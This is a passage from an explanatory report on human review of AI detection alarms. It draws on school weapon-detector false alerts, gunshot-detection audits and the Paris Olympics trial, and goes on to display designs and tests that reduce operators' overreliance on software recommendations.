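The alert figures also don't show whether the system makes more mistakes about some students than others. The inspector general found no bias and noted that the software doesn't consider race or gender. But software that has no information about race can still make more errors with dark skin in poor light. Checking for this would require comparing how often the system wrongly flags students of different groups in similar conditions. That comparison wouldn't show whether the people who act on the alerts are biased. Allen's grandfather has asked whether the principal would have contacted anyone if the students had been white.

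ZeroEyes' figures for 2026 are about 4,000 alerts and more than 160 police apprehensions. Both are company claims. Dividing one by the other gives 4 per cent, but this is not an accuracy rate, for several reasons:

- A person with a real gun may leave before the police arrive, so a correct alert leads to no apprehension.
- Police may apprehend somebody who turns out to be unarmed. They handcuffed the students at Kenwood because of a false alert.
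- One alert can lead to several apprehensions, and several alerts can concern the same person.
- Guns that the software misses appear in neither figure.

To calculate the positive predictive value, the company would need to record what the object in each alert turned out to be. It told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. That count is closer to the data needed, but it combines real and fake guns, which call for different responses. The Florida district has given no figures on confirmed threats either. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm-detection algorithms work well scientifically but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

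### Reviewers who listen for gunshots

A reviewer can correct software only if she can interpret what the sensor shows. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a detector that looked for hidden weapons in the way people and objects disturb Wi-Fi signals. The school switched it off after it kept mistaking binders, water bottles and battery packs for weapons. A reviewer could recognise a water bottle in a camera picture, but a disturbed radio signal is much harder to interpret, so she would probably have to ask somebody at the school to search the bag.

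Atlas of Surveillance's *Baltimore County Police Department* explains that police forces use microphones on street lights and buildings to detect gunfire, and that software works out where a bang came from. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so if a bang reaches one microphone a second before another, its source is about 343 metres nearer to the first. That places the source somewhere along a curve. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the source should lie where the two cross, though echoes from buildings can shift the result.

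The best-known system, ShotSpotter, also classifies the sound, for instance as gunfire or fireworks. Before police receive an alert, staff at a distant review centre listen to the recording, look at its waveform and confirm or change the label. Because they consider several possible readings of the same sound, their job resembles choosing from a candidate list more than checking a gun alert does.

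*Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech* (Associated Press, 2023) reports a 2021 company estimate that reviewers reversed the software's decision about 10 per cent of the time. This shows that reviewers don't simply approve the software's decisions, but not that they make them more accurate, because some of the decisions they reversed may have been correct.

City audits have tried to find out how many alerts were real. Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021), in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police records showed evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1 per cent. New York City's Comptroller published an audit in 2024 that divides the alerts more usefully. Its figures for June 2023 were:

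| Result of the police visit | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |
| Police could not confirm a shooting | 771 | 82% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

Between 13 and 95 per cent of the alerts were real, depending on how many of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were shootings. Both extremes are unlikely, but the audit can't narrow the range much because gunfire, like fireworks, can leave officers with little to find. Somebody may fire into the air and drive off with the gun, leaving no victim. A revolver doesn't eject its cartridge cases, and officers searching a dark street can miss those from a pistol.

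The company has claimed 97 per cent accuracy, based largely on the errors that police forces report to it. Officers can rarely prove that a bang they didn't hear wasn't a shot, so this method counts most doubtful alerts as correct. Counting only the 47 unfounded alerts as errors would give 95 per cent for New York. The confirmation rate, by contrast, counts every doubtful alert against the system.

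A police force cannot tell from either measure whether the reviewers help. To find out, it would need both the software's and the reviewer's labels for sounds with known causes, such as test shots and fireworks. The confirmation rate is still useful for planning patrols, because it shows how often officers who answer an alert will find something they can act on.

### Abandoned bags at the Paris Olympics

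Around the 2024 Olympics, France tried software that searches camera footage for certain events. A 2023 law allowed it to look for eight kinds, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires, people on the ground and overly dense crowds. It could not use face recognition. The Paris police and the transport operators RATP and SNCF tested it on their cameras, and their staff looked at each alert and decided whether to respond.

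A committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a member of France's Council of State, reported in early 2025 that the software's performance varied greatly with the task, the place and the camera position. The software did fairly well at detecting people who had entered a forbidden area. It did less well at estimating the density of a crowd, where people hide one another from the camera.

Abandoned objects were particularly hard. SNCF received 270 alerts for them, of which 62 per cent were false and only 21 were relevant. In the remaining 80 or so, the software had presumably found a real object that didn't matter, such as a suitcase whose owner was standing nearby. A camera can show that nobody has touched a bag for two minutes, but not which person nearby owns it.

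The software and the camera positions caused most of these failures. The reviewers could look at the station and dismiss an alert, and no alert sent armed officers anywhere by itself. Each alert named a type of event, such as "abandoned object", and gave no other explanations for what the camera had picked up. A list that added "owner nearby" might have reminded staff to check, but they could already see the people on the platform. The main harm was the time staff spent on about 250 alerts that led to nothing.

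### Would a list have prevented the errors?

The table compares the points of failure. "Handover" means passing the reviewer's decision to those who act on it.

| Case | Sensor and software | Reviewer | Handover | Alternatives shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood | Took crisps for a gun | Supplier forwarded the alert, district cancelled it | Failed | None reported |
| Florida | Took a clarinet for a gun | Apparently confirmed it | Passed on the error | None reported |
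| Nashville | Gun out of view or too far away | Received no alert | Never began | None |
| Gunshot alerts | Error rate uncertain | Can change the label | Varies by city | Several labels |
| French trial, abandoned objects | Many false alerts | Decided whether to respond | No failure reported | None reported |

A candidate list would have had the best chance of helping the suppliers' reviewers at Kenwood and in Florida. An analyst who saw "gun" and "musical instrument" side by side might have looked for the keys of a clarinet. But the software would have needed a label for musical instruments, and a system trained mainly to find guns may not have one. A ranked list also might not have changed the analyst's mind. If the first entry at Kenwood had still been "gun" at 90 per cent, the other entries would have shared the remaining 10. In Rovira's battlefield simulation, people followed wrong rankings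 even when the screen showed three options.

The district's reviewers at Kenwood recognised the crisps without a list of possible explanations. Such a list also wouldn't have told the principal that the reviewers had already closed the alert. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that dispatch systems log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before they send officers. A dispatcher who checked the Kenwood alert at 7:21 would have seen that it had been closed a quarter of an hour earlier.

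## Which displays and working methods reduce overreliance?

Most measures against overreliance try to get the operator to look at the evidence herself, as the district's reviewers at Kenwood did when they caught the software's error by looking at the picture for a minute or two. Some make her think before she reads the machine's assessment, and others make the assessment easier to check. Several have worked in experiments, mostly with lay people and simple tasks. But they often make people reject more good advice or work more slowly, and the depot's operator has only about a minute.

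### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The operator could watch the clip and press "person" or "no person" before seeing the software's assessment, so that an answer such as "animal" can't influence her first judgment. Researchers call methods like this cognitive forcing. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes three others: people have to ask for the AI's answer, wait 30 seconds for it, or work from the AI's explanation without the answer.

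*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports that in earlier experiments, such methods made people follow fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Le and colleagues review studies that found the same problem among radiologists. Those who decided first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

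A recorded first judgment also shows where the operator and the software disagree. In the earlier example, they disagreed on 26 of 100 alarms, including eight of the ten that the software got wrong. A centre can replay the disputed alarms again or have a second person review them.

The centre can also use the record to hold operators accountable. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer commission and omission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. Holding them accountable only for a separate tracking task didn't help. A centre that judges its operators by the number of alarms they close per hour is probably holding them accountable for the wrong thing.

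Even one button press to record a first judgment makes alarms wait much longer in a busy centre. Suppose it adds four seconds to each of the 2,000 daily alarms, raising the handling time from 30 seconds to 34. The average wait before the operator opens an alarm then rises from 34 seconds to 63, which is too long for the depot. If the centre asked for a first judgment on only one alarm in five, the average wait would be about 38 seconds.

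### Evidence for and against each candidate

Judging first doesn't help people who then cling to a wrong judgment, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did in 1988. After the shootdown, the US Navy ran a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which produced a prototype display for the officers who decide whether a ship fires. One panel listed the evidence that an aircraft was a threat, the evidence that it wasn't, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to believe either. At the depot, an assumption might read "If this is a worker, he didn't use his badge", which the operator can check. The Navy tested the display as a whole, so its trials can't show how much this panel contributed.

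The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a similar approach, evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The software filters out unlikely options and supplies evidence for and against whichever option the person wants to examine, instead of recommending an answer and defending it. In an example from *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), the software narrows the possible diagnoses of a skin condition to melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, then lists the evidence for and against each. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool for skin images that builds its evidence from concepts instead of individual pixels. At a fence, useful concepts would be "upright", "four legs" and "carrying something", which an operator can check at a glance.

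To measure how strong a clue is, Le and colleagues use the weight of evidence:

weight = log [*P*(clue | candidate) / *P*(clue | all other candidates)].

A positive weight supports the candidate, and a negative weight counts against it. For "intruder" at the depot, the warm, person-sized shape gives a ratio of 0.90 to 0.32, or 2.8, and the unused badge reader gives 0.95 to 0.67, or 1.4. Their formula adds the logarithms of the two ratios, which is the same as multiplying the ratios. The product is 4, which would raise the probability of an intruder from 2 per cent to about 8.

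The full calculation gave 18 per cent. The two figures differ because "all other candidates" combines workers, animals and sensor faults. The warm shape rules out most animals and faults, and the badge reader rules out most workers, so the two clues together are much stronger than either looks alone. Comparing the candidates in pairs avoids the problem:

| Clue | Intruder or worker? | Intruder or animal? | Intruder or sensor fault? |
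|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, person-sized shape | no help | 9 to 1 for intruder | 18 to 1 for intruder |
| No badge used | 9.5 to 1 for intruder | almost no help | almost no help |

The operator can also use the pairs to see what to check. Only the badge reader distinguishes an intruder from a worker, so if she doubts the badge reader, the software can't help her choose between them.

Le and colleagues also let the person reduce a clue's weight, even to zero. For example, if a worker calls to say he forgot his badge, the operator could set the badge clue's weight to zero. This would lower the probability of an intruder from 18 to about 5 per cent, without counting the call itself as evidence for a worker.

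### Do people use the evidence?

Two experiments on evaluative AI had different results. Le and colleagues asked people recruited online to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices without a prediction. The third group made more accurate decisions than the first and agreed with fewer of the AI's wrong predictions, although they also disagreed with slightly more of its right ones.

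The participants' written reasons show that the third group relied more on the displayed evidence and less on their own background knowledge. This has both benefits and drawbacks for a monitoring centre, which employs operators partly because they have information that isn't in the software.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement. Participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, using 20 facts about each person. They could earn up to £6 extra for accuracy. Some worked alone, and others saw a recommendation, the evidence or both. In the version closest to Miller's proposal, participants had to click separate buttons to see the evidence for and against, and they made little use of it.

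The tasks may explain part of the difference. With only two possible answers, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so a two-sided display adds little to an ordinary explanation. The house-price task had three possible answers, and the depot has four. Le and colleagues' participants also saw the evidence without having to ask for it. Kornowicz's study had only four estimates per person, so it could have missed a modest benefit. For the depot, showing a few words of evidence automatically seems safer, because an operator in a hurry is unlikely to click for more.

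### Preparing the operator before the alarm

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested software that helps people before anything goes wrong. Thirty-two airline pilots each flew three simulated flights, and on every flight they had to choose another airport for landing. Eight pilots used each of four displays. The first display was a plain table of airports that appeared in an emergency. The second recommended up to three of them. The third, which the researchers call continuous support, showed the table throughout the flight and marked possible problems in yellow or red, but recommended nothing. The fourth combined continuous support with recommendations in an emergency.

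On the third flight, a power cut closed Hamburg airport. The software recommended Hanover, which was already filling with other diverted aircraft. The software did not consider traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

| Display | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
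| Continuous support and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The difference between one pilot and six would be unlikely to arise by chance, so the result is fairly good evidence that recommendations misled pilots on this flight. It is weak evidence that continuous support protected them, because the difference between six and three would arise in about three out of ten such experiments even if the two displays worked equally well.

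Continuous support could itself mislead pilots. The software marked slightly wet runways in red, including the one at Berlin, a sensible alternative to Hanover. Pilots with the plain table noted the wet runway and moved on, but many of the others found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe. A red outline around a shape at the depot's fence could have the same effect on an operator before they read any text.

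The benefits in speed were clearer. After an engine failure on the first flight, pilots with any of the three AI displays decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner than those with the plain table. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea on the second flight, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence for this difference is weaker. Many of them had already picked Casablanca in case of an urgent problem, so they only needed the recommendation to confirm their plan. Preparation helped less on the third flight, because the pilots had mostly planned for an urgent landing but had plenty of time.

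At the depot, a prepared operator would know before 02:40 that nobody has booked night work, that one camera has fogged up and that thieves are active in the district. An operator with forty sites can't remember all this, so the software should show it in one line above the footage. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the system's greatest benefit was quick access to the information, which suggests that a centre could gain a good deal from showing it, even without any AI.

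### A second answer that is also wrong

Showing people an AI's top two predictions, or adding advice from another AI or from other people, has reduced overreliance in some situations, according to Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their own experiment instead tested having the AI explain why its choice was better than an alternative.

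The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people with different goals and levels of fitness. The AI was right in ten cases out of 14. One group worked without it. The other four saw its choice with these explanations:

| Explanation | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|
| Reasons for the AI's choice | 58% |
| Comparison with a choice many people would make | 58% |
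| Comparison with a random alternative | 54% |
| Comparison with the participant's own earlier choice | 59% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the comparisons failed because, when the AI was wrong, the popular alternative was even worse, so participants chose the better of two poor options. A random alternative would have been right about one time in six when the AI was wrong. Overreliance was slightly lower in the group shown random alternatives, which fits this explanation, but the difference is far too small to confirm it.

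The last row matters for anyone who plans to record operators' first judgments. In earlier studies, people who decided before seeing advice were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the last row's study, people also decided first but then read an argument against their choice, and the protection disappeared. So after the depot's operator presses "person", the screen should show her evidence for both "person" and "animal", not just a case for "animal".

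Comparisons did help people learn. In a later test without the AI, participants who had seen the popular alternative chose correctly 47 per cent of the time, after adjusting for their earlier scores. Those who had seen only reasons for the AI's choice chose correctly 39 per cent of the time, and those who had never had the AI did so 32 per cent of the time. Comparisons may therefore be more useful in training than during an alarm.

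When a screen compares two candidates, the second should be one that would change the operator's response, even if it is third in probability. A depot screen that compared only the two most likely candidates, "animal" and "worker", would omit the true cause whenever it was an intruder. Asking a colleague helps most when the colleague has another source of information, such as a second camera or a phone call to the site.

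### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the AI's answer much easier to check, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran the maze experiments mentioned earlier. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI named the right one 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

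The drawn route made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance on large ones (50 by 50 squares), because checking whether the line crossed a wall took much less effort than solving the maze. A written route ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, presumably because people had to trace each step themselves.

The researchers then made the mistakes obvious by changing the colour of the route after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer. Each saw three wrong answers, 45 in all, so even if people followed 5 per cent of such answers on average, this result would occur about one time in ten. People also followed fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

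Real explanations rarely reveal errors so clearly. A route through a wall is always wrong, but "person-sized warm shape" may accurately describe a deer. At the depot, the closest equivalent is to outline on the footage whatever the software has called an animal. If the outline surrounds a man with a bag, the operator can see the error at a glance. A paragraph about body temperature and speed would be more like the written route.

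An outline can also help without a label. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that shows pathologists which parts of an image may contain a tumour but doesn't reveal how it has classified them. Its designers set the threshold low so that it would miss few tumours. A depot could show the operator unlabelled outlines while she makes her first judgment. The outlines would still draw her attention away from the rest of the picture, so the footage should run long enough to show anyone who follows the fox.

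### Interrupting a quick acceptance

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two ways to make people pause before they accept a machine's answer. A "reflection machine" shows the user questions, such as what else could explain the data. A "defeater" presents a reason for doubt, which may concern the reliability of the data or support a different conclusion. At the depot, "this lens is wet" would cast doubt on the data, and "the shape climbed the fence upright" would be evidence against "animal".

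Jovchevski and colleagues make a philosophical argument and report no trial of their own. They accept that people who must decide within seconds may have no time for questions such as "Have you considered other causes?", that too many warnings could overload an operator, and that operators could come to answer compulsory questions without reading them. They suggest varying the questions and fitting them to the case.

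A warning also adds more information when its counter-evidence comes from outside the software's calculation, such as from a second camera or a recent run of faults in the same sensor. If the software already had data showing that the shape had climbed upright, its probability for "animal" should have taken that into account. Repeating the fact may help the operator notice it, but she shouldn't treat it as additional evidence.

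The depot's screen should interrupt the operator only when she is about to close an alarm despite specific evidence that could change her decision. If each interruption took ten seconds, interrupting her on 100 of the centre's 2,000 daily alarms would take about 17 minutes, while interrupting her on all of them would take more than five and a half hours.

### Practice with the machine's mistakes

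Training can show operators how the software fails before they have to rely on it in a real alarm. The experiments above give only indirect evidence about such training. In the earlier study of first impressions, people who saw a system's weaknesses early made fewer errors but then underrated the system. All of Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants practised with the AI, saw it make mistakes and learned immediately whether their own answers were right. They still followed its wrong answers more often when the mazes were harder to check, so operators who have practised still need a good display.

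A centre should train its operators to recognise the particular errors its software makes. They could watch clips of a crouching man labelled "animal", a worker in a thick coat labelled "sensor fault" and a sensor fault labelled "person". This would teach them when to doubt the software, whereas a general warning that it makes mistakes might only make them distrust it everywhere.

Showing too many errors in training may make operators trust the software too little. If ten of the 40 clips in a session have wrong labels, operators may conclude that the software is wrong a quarter of the time. If its real error rate is 10 per cent, they would then reject too much good advice. The trainer can tell them the real rate and include plenty of ordinary alarms that the software labelled correctly.

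Short tests during a shift, modelled on the weapon images that airports insert into X-ray pictures, would keep operators in practice. Ten test clips a day at 30 seconds each would take five minutes of the centre's time. The system would have to identify a clip as a test before anyone could dispatch a patrol. Otherwise, an operator might send a guard to respond to a test while a real intruder was at another site.

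### When to withhold the list

In the image-labelling trial, very long lists were no more useful than no assistance, so a system might do better to withhold them. Kornowicz cites another experiment in which participants always saw the AI's explanation, but saw its recommendation only when it was likely to be right for that case. They thought more independently and relied less on the AI when it was wrong.

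The depot's list has only four possible causes, but it can still be uninformative. Suppose fog leaves the probabilities at the depot's base rates, with "animal" at 50 per cent and "intruder" at 2 per cent. Putting "animal, 50 per cent" at the top of the screen would suggest that the software had recognised an animal, even though the sensors had added no information. Displaying "The sensors can't separate these causes" would be less misleading.

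The alarm has to stay on the screen, because an operator could take an empty panel for the all-clear. At this depot, a 2 per cent chance of an intruder is also just high enough for a guard visit to pay for itself, so the operator can't safely ignore the alarm. She needs another source of information, such as a different camera or the loudspeaker. Zhang and colleagues describe a proposed sepsis diagnosis tool that suggests which laboratory tests would most reduce the uncertainty. A depot screen could similarly suggest the most useful next check.

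### A screen for the depot alarm

At 02:40, the depot's screen could open with the footage, beginning ten seconds before the alarm, and a thin white outline around the moving shape. A line above it would read "No night work booked, north camera clear". The candidates would stay hidden until the operator pressed "person", "no person" or "cannot tell". After that, this panel would appear beside the footage, which would keep playing:

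| Candidate | Usual share of alarms | This alarm | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | 2% | 18% | Person-sized warm shape, no badge used | None |
| Worker | 28% | 26% | Person-sized warm shape | No badge used |
| Animal | 50% | 47% | None | Person-sized warm shape |
| Sensor fault | 20% | 9% | None | Person-sized warm shape |

"None of these" and "cannot tell" would appear below the panel, with the note "A guard visit pays for itself above 2 per cent intruder" beneath them. The response buttons would be separate from the candidates, so the operator could send a guard without having to claim that the shape is an intruder.

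The operator sees the footage first because a wrong label can do the most harm before she has formed her own view. The outline is meant to make checking quick, and it is white because red caused problems for the pilots. The list always shows all four causes, so it can't omit "intruder". Listing every cause would be impractical if there were forty.

The screen gives probabilities because words such as "likely" are too imprecise to show whether a probability is above or below 2 per cent, but it should show them only if the centre has checked their calibration. The column of usual shares shows how far this alarm differs from an ordinary one. The operator would miss the difference if she noticed only that "animal" has the highest probability.

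If the footage convinces the operator that the shape is a person, only "intruder" and "worker" remain, at about 40 and 60 per cent. The software could make this adjustment after she presses "person". It probably shouldn't do so automatically, because a quick press doesn't mean she is certain, and the new figures would seem to confirm her judgment when they only repeat it.

"None of these" and "cannot tell" should be separate buttons, because a single "other" button would not distinguish a new kind of event from a bad picture. The operator needs "none of these" when the picture clearly shows something the software has no name for, such as a child fetching a ball. Choosing it should open a box for a few words to pass on to the guard. She needs "cannot tell" when the picture isn't enough to decide, and choosing it should bring up the next check.

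Several of these choices rest on judgment, because none of the experiments described so far settles them:

- The order stays the same for every alarm, with "intruder" at the top. Operators will learn where to look, and a few extra guard visits cost less than a missed theft. But a permanent first place could also make "intruder" seem more likely than it is, or teach operators to skip it.
- Each candidate has one short entry on each side. More evidence might improve some decisions but would take longer to read.
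- The two extra buttons give the operator a way out of a bad list. In the trial that banned answers outside the list, people did better with the ban, so the buttons may cost some correct answers. They are worth having if they catch a few serious events.
- The first judgment has only three options. Asking her to choose among all four causes would record more but take longer.

The trials also tested the parts separately, on different people and tasks. The parts might work less well together, for instance if the operator hurried through the first judgment to get to the probabilities.

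### What fits into 30 seconds

The times in this table are estimates for the depot, and a centre would have to measure its own.

| Measure | Time during the alarm | Use in a 30-second decision |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | 4 seconds | Yes, when an intruder is plausible |
| Evidence for and against | 8 seconds | Yes, in a few words |
| Information about the site | 2 seconds | Yes, if prepared beforehand |
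| Second person | 30 seconds or more | No, except after sending the patrol |
| Outline on the footage | 1 second | Yes |
| Question or counter-evidence | 10 seconds | Only when the evidence conflicts |
| Practice with errors | None | Yes, in training |
| Withholding an uninformative list | None | Yes |

The first judgment, the evidence, the site information and the outline together take about 15 of the 30 seconds available for a decision, which leaves about 15 for watching the footage. A compulsory 30-second wait before the machine's answer would use up all the available time. Adding an interruption to the other steps would leave five seconds for the footage, so the interruption should replace the evidence panel.

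Sending the patrol early can give the operator more time to check. Since a visit is already worth its cost, she can dispatch the guard first, then ring the site or ask a colleague during his five-minute drive. If she finds a worker, she can call the guard back. As Kenwood showed, this works only if the cancellation reaches the person on the way.

On the windy night with 167 alarms an hour, the operator has less than 22 seconds for each alarm, which is too little time to use the full screen. The centre should then drop the first judgment and the written evidence before it shortens the footage, because she needs the footage to see whether the software has mistaken a man for a fox.

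## How can human review be tested, and what does the law require of it?

The depot's screen combines measures that researchers tested separately, so a monitoring centre would have to check whether its operators judge well when the measures are used together. The easiest figures to collect are how often operators agree with the software and how often they are right, but neither figure shows whether operators are exercising judgment.

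### What agreement and accuracy leave out

Two operators can agree with the software equally often but differ greatly in how well they judge when it is right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) discusses a case in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. For example, suppose the software and an operator must each label three alarms as either "person" or "no person". The software gets two right, and the operator agrees with it on two. If she accepts both right answers and corrects the wrong one, she is right about all three. If she accepts the wrong answer and rejects one of the right ones, she is right about only one.

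A very high agreement rate is more informative if we also know how accurate the software is. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. If the system were right 95 per cent of the time, the officers could have corrected every error. If it were right only 80 per cent of the time, they must have accepted at least 15 of the 20 errors in every hundred cases.

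Overall accuracy has a similar weakness. An operator who accepts everything from software that is right 97 per cent of the time will be right equally often. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes this as merely complying with the system. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

If operators record a first judgment, a centre can measure this directly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts disagreements by who was right and whether the person then switched. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) turns the same counts into two rates, which in plain words are:

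right advice accepted = helpful switches / (helpful switches + right advice rejected)

wrong advice resisted = wrong advice rejected / (wrong advice rejected + harmful switches).

In the earlier example, the software was right about 18 of the 26 disputed alarms and the operator was right about the other eight. Suppose she switches to the software's answer on 15 of the 18 and six of the eight. Her accuracy rises from 80 to 89 per cent, but this is little evidence that she can tell right advice from wrong. She accepts 83 per cent of the right advice and resists only 25 per cent of the wrong advice. Someone who switched at random in four out of five disagreements, without looking at the picture again, would score about 88 per cent.

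### Three scores for a candidate list

An operator can reject the first entry on a list and still choose another that is wrong. The centre should therefore score each operator separately on alarms whose true cause is first on the list, lower down, or missing from it. The table gives an invented example for two sites.

| True cause | Operators right | Share of alarms, old site | Share of alarms, new site |
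|---|---|---|---|
| First on the list | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Lower down | 70% | 15% | 25% |
| Missing | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| **Overall score** | | **88%** | **72.5%** |

At the old site, the overall score is 0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.05 × 30, or 88 per cent. The operators are just as good at the new site, but the software's coverage there is 75 per cent instead of 95. A manager who saw only the overall scores might send the operators for training when the model needs recalibrating.

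Much weaker operators could also score 88 per cent at the old site. A team would do so if it was right about all the alarms in the first row, 53 per cent of those in the second and none of those in the third. That team would never notice that a list lacked the true cause, and its score would fall to about 63 per cent at the new site.

These calculations assume that the operators' three rates stay the same across sites. A run of bad lists might make operators more suspicious, which would help when the true cause is missing from the list and hurt when the first entry is right. The centre should also score intruder alarms separately. It should record the response as well as the label, because an operator who presses "cannot tell" and sends a guard to a real intruder has handled the alarm well.

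### Planting cases with known answers

Everyday records can't supply the three scores, because the centre rarely learns what caused an alarm that an operator closed. Rechecking a random sample doesn't help much when intruders are rare. Suppose operators miss one intruder every two days among 2,000 daily alarms, and a supervisor rechecks 5 per cent of the alarms. Her sample would include a missed intruder about once every 40 days, and she might miss it too. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, which would improve the odds, but it warns that any harm may already have happened by the time of the check.

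Airports solve the problem by creating cases whose answers they know. Threat image projection keeps screeners in practice and records whether they find each inserted weapon. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum have to take extra training and pass an image test before they return to work.

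The average hit rate was 88 per cent at the airport the researchers studied, but screeners could recognise some of the inserted pictures as fakes. The researchers asked 51 of the airport's screeners to rate 600 test images. The screeners considered 34 per cent unrealistic, because the threat was oddly placed or aligned, or because no terrorist would have hidden it there. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. Of the images with a threat in baggage, 8 per cent seemed unrealistic, compared with 65 per cent of those with a threat among loose items in a tray.

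Planted threats that screeners can recognise as tests inflate the hit rate. If the screeners had found every threat in the unrealistic third, they would have found only about 82 per cent of the others. That assumption is extreme, but Riz à Porta and colleagues also expect the hit rate to overstate how many real threats screeners find. The hit rate is more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on planted threats also tend to do well in a certification test.

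A monitoring centre could avoid clumsy insertions by replaying whole clips from its own cameras. Airports similarly show screeners complete images of bags that staff have checked beforehand, but this works only where screeners can't see the real bag. Remote operators can't see the site directly, but they may be able to switch to a live camera, so the clip has to match the current season, weather and parked vehicles. To find out whether operators still recognise the tests, the centre could occasionally ask them to guess which of the previous day's alarms were planted.

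Planting an intruder tests only whether operators detect one. To test overreliance, the centre also has to plant a wrong assessment, such as a list that puts "animal" first when the camera shows a crouching man. Jakubik and colleagues designed their loan experiment this way. Each participant judged 12 applications with AI recommendations. Four of the recommendations were wrong, two in favour of a bad loan and two against a good one. Errors in both directions matter because otherwise someone who distrusts the AI would look like a good judge.

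In their pilot with 121 lay participants, people who saw the predicted financial result of each option followed the AI more often, particularly when it was wrong. The depot's screen could be tested for a similar effect, because it has a line stating when a guard visit pays for itself. That line gives a general threshold, whereas the participants saw a prediction for each loan, but it could still lead operators to trust a doubtful probability too much.

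The wrong lists should come from the software itself, because invented mistakes may be too easy or too hard to spot. A centre can collect them by running the software on old footage with known causes and keeping the cases it got wrong.

### How many planted cases are enough?

Suppose operators accept about 20 per cent of wrong assessments and the centre wants to estimate this rate to within five percentage points. The usual formula for 95 per cent confidence is

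*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the expected rate and *d* the margin. Here that is 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05², or about 246 cases. All 246 must have a wrong assessment, since an alarm that the software got right can't show how often people accept its errors. At ten planted cases a day, the test would take about 25 days.

To estimate all three rates in the invented example with equal precision, the centre would need 73 cases with the true cause first, 323 with it lower down and 323 with it missing. That makes 719 cases, or 72 days of testing.

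The judgments also have to be independent. If ten operators each judge the same 25 clips, the centre has 250 judgments, but one clip of a man in fog may fool nearly everyone. With a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same clip, the 250 judgments carry about as much information as 68 independent ones, and the margin of error widens from five points to more than nine. A better test uses many clips and shows each to only a few operators.

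An individual operator's score is much less certain. After 25 wrong assessments, a score of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so a supervisor can't use it to rank her staff. She might still be able to use a year of scores to identify an operator who needs more practice.

### Comparing operator, machine and both

These scores don't show whether the software improves the work. To find out, the centre needs results on comparable clips from operators alone, the software alone and operators using the software. Suppose they are right about 80, 90 and 88 per cent of the clips respectively. The software appears to raise the operators' accuracy by eight points, but the centre needs the software-only result to see that the operators appear to lower the software's accuracy by two. The operators may still be worth having if they catch the intruders that the software misses,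 so the centre also has to compare the types of error.

To learn whether a candidate list is worth the extra reading time, the centre also needs to test operators with a single answer. Each operator could judge half of the clips with a list and half with one answer, and her colleagues could judge the same clips with the displays swapped. If the list reduced the rate of accepting wrong assessments from 20 to 10 per cent, the centre would need about 200 wrong assessments with each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

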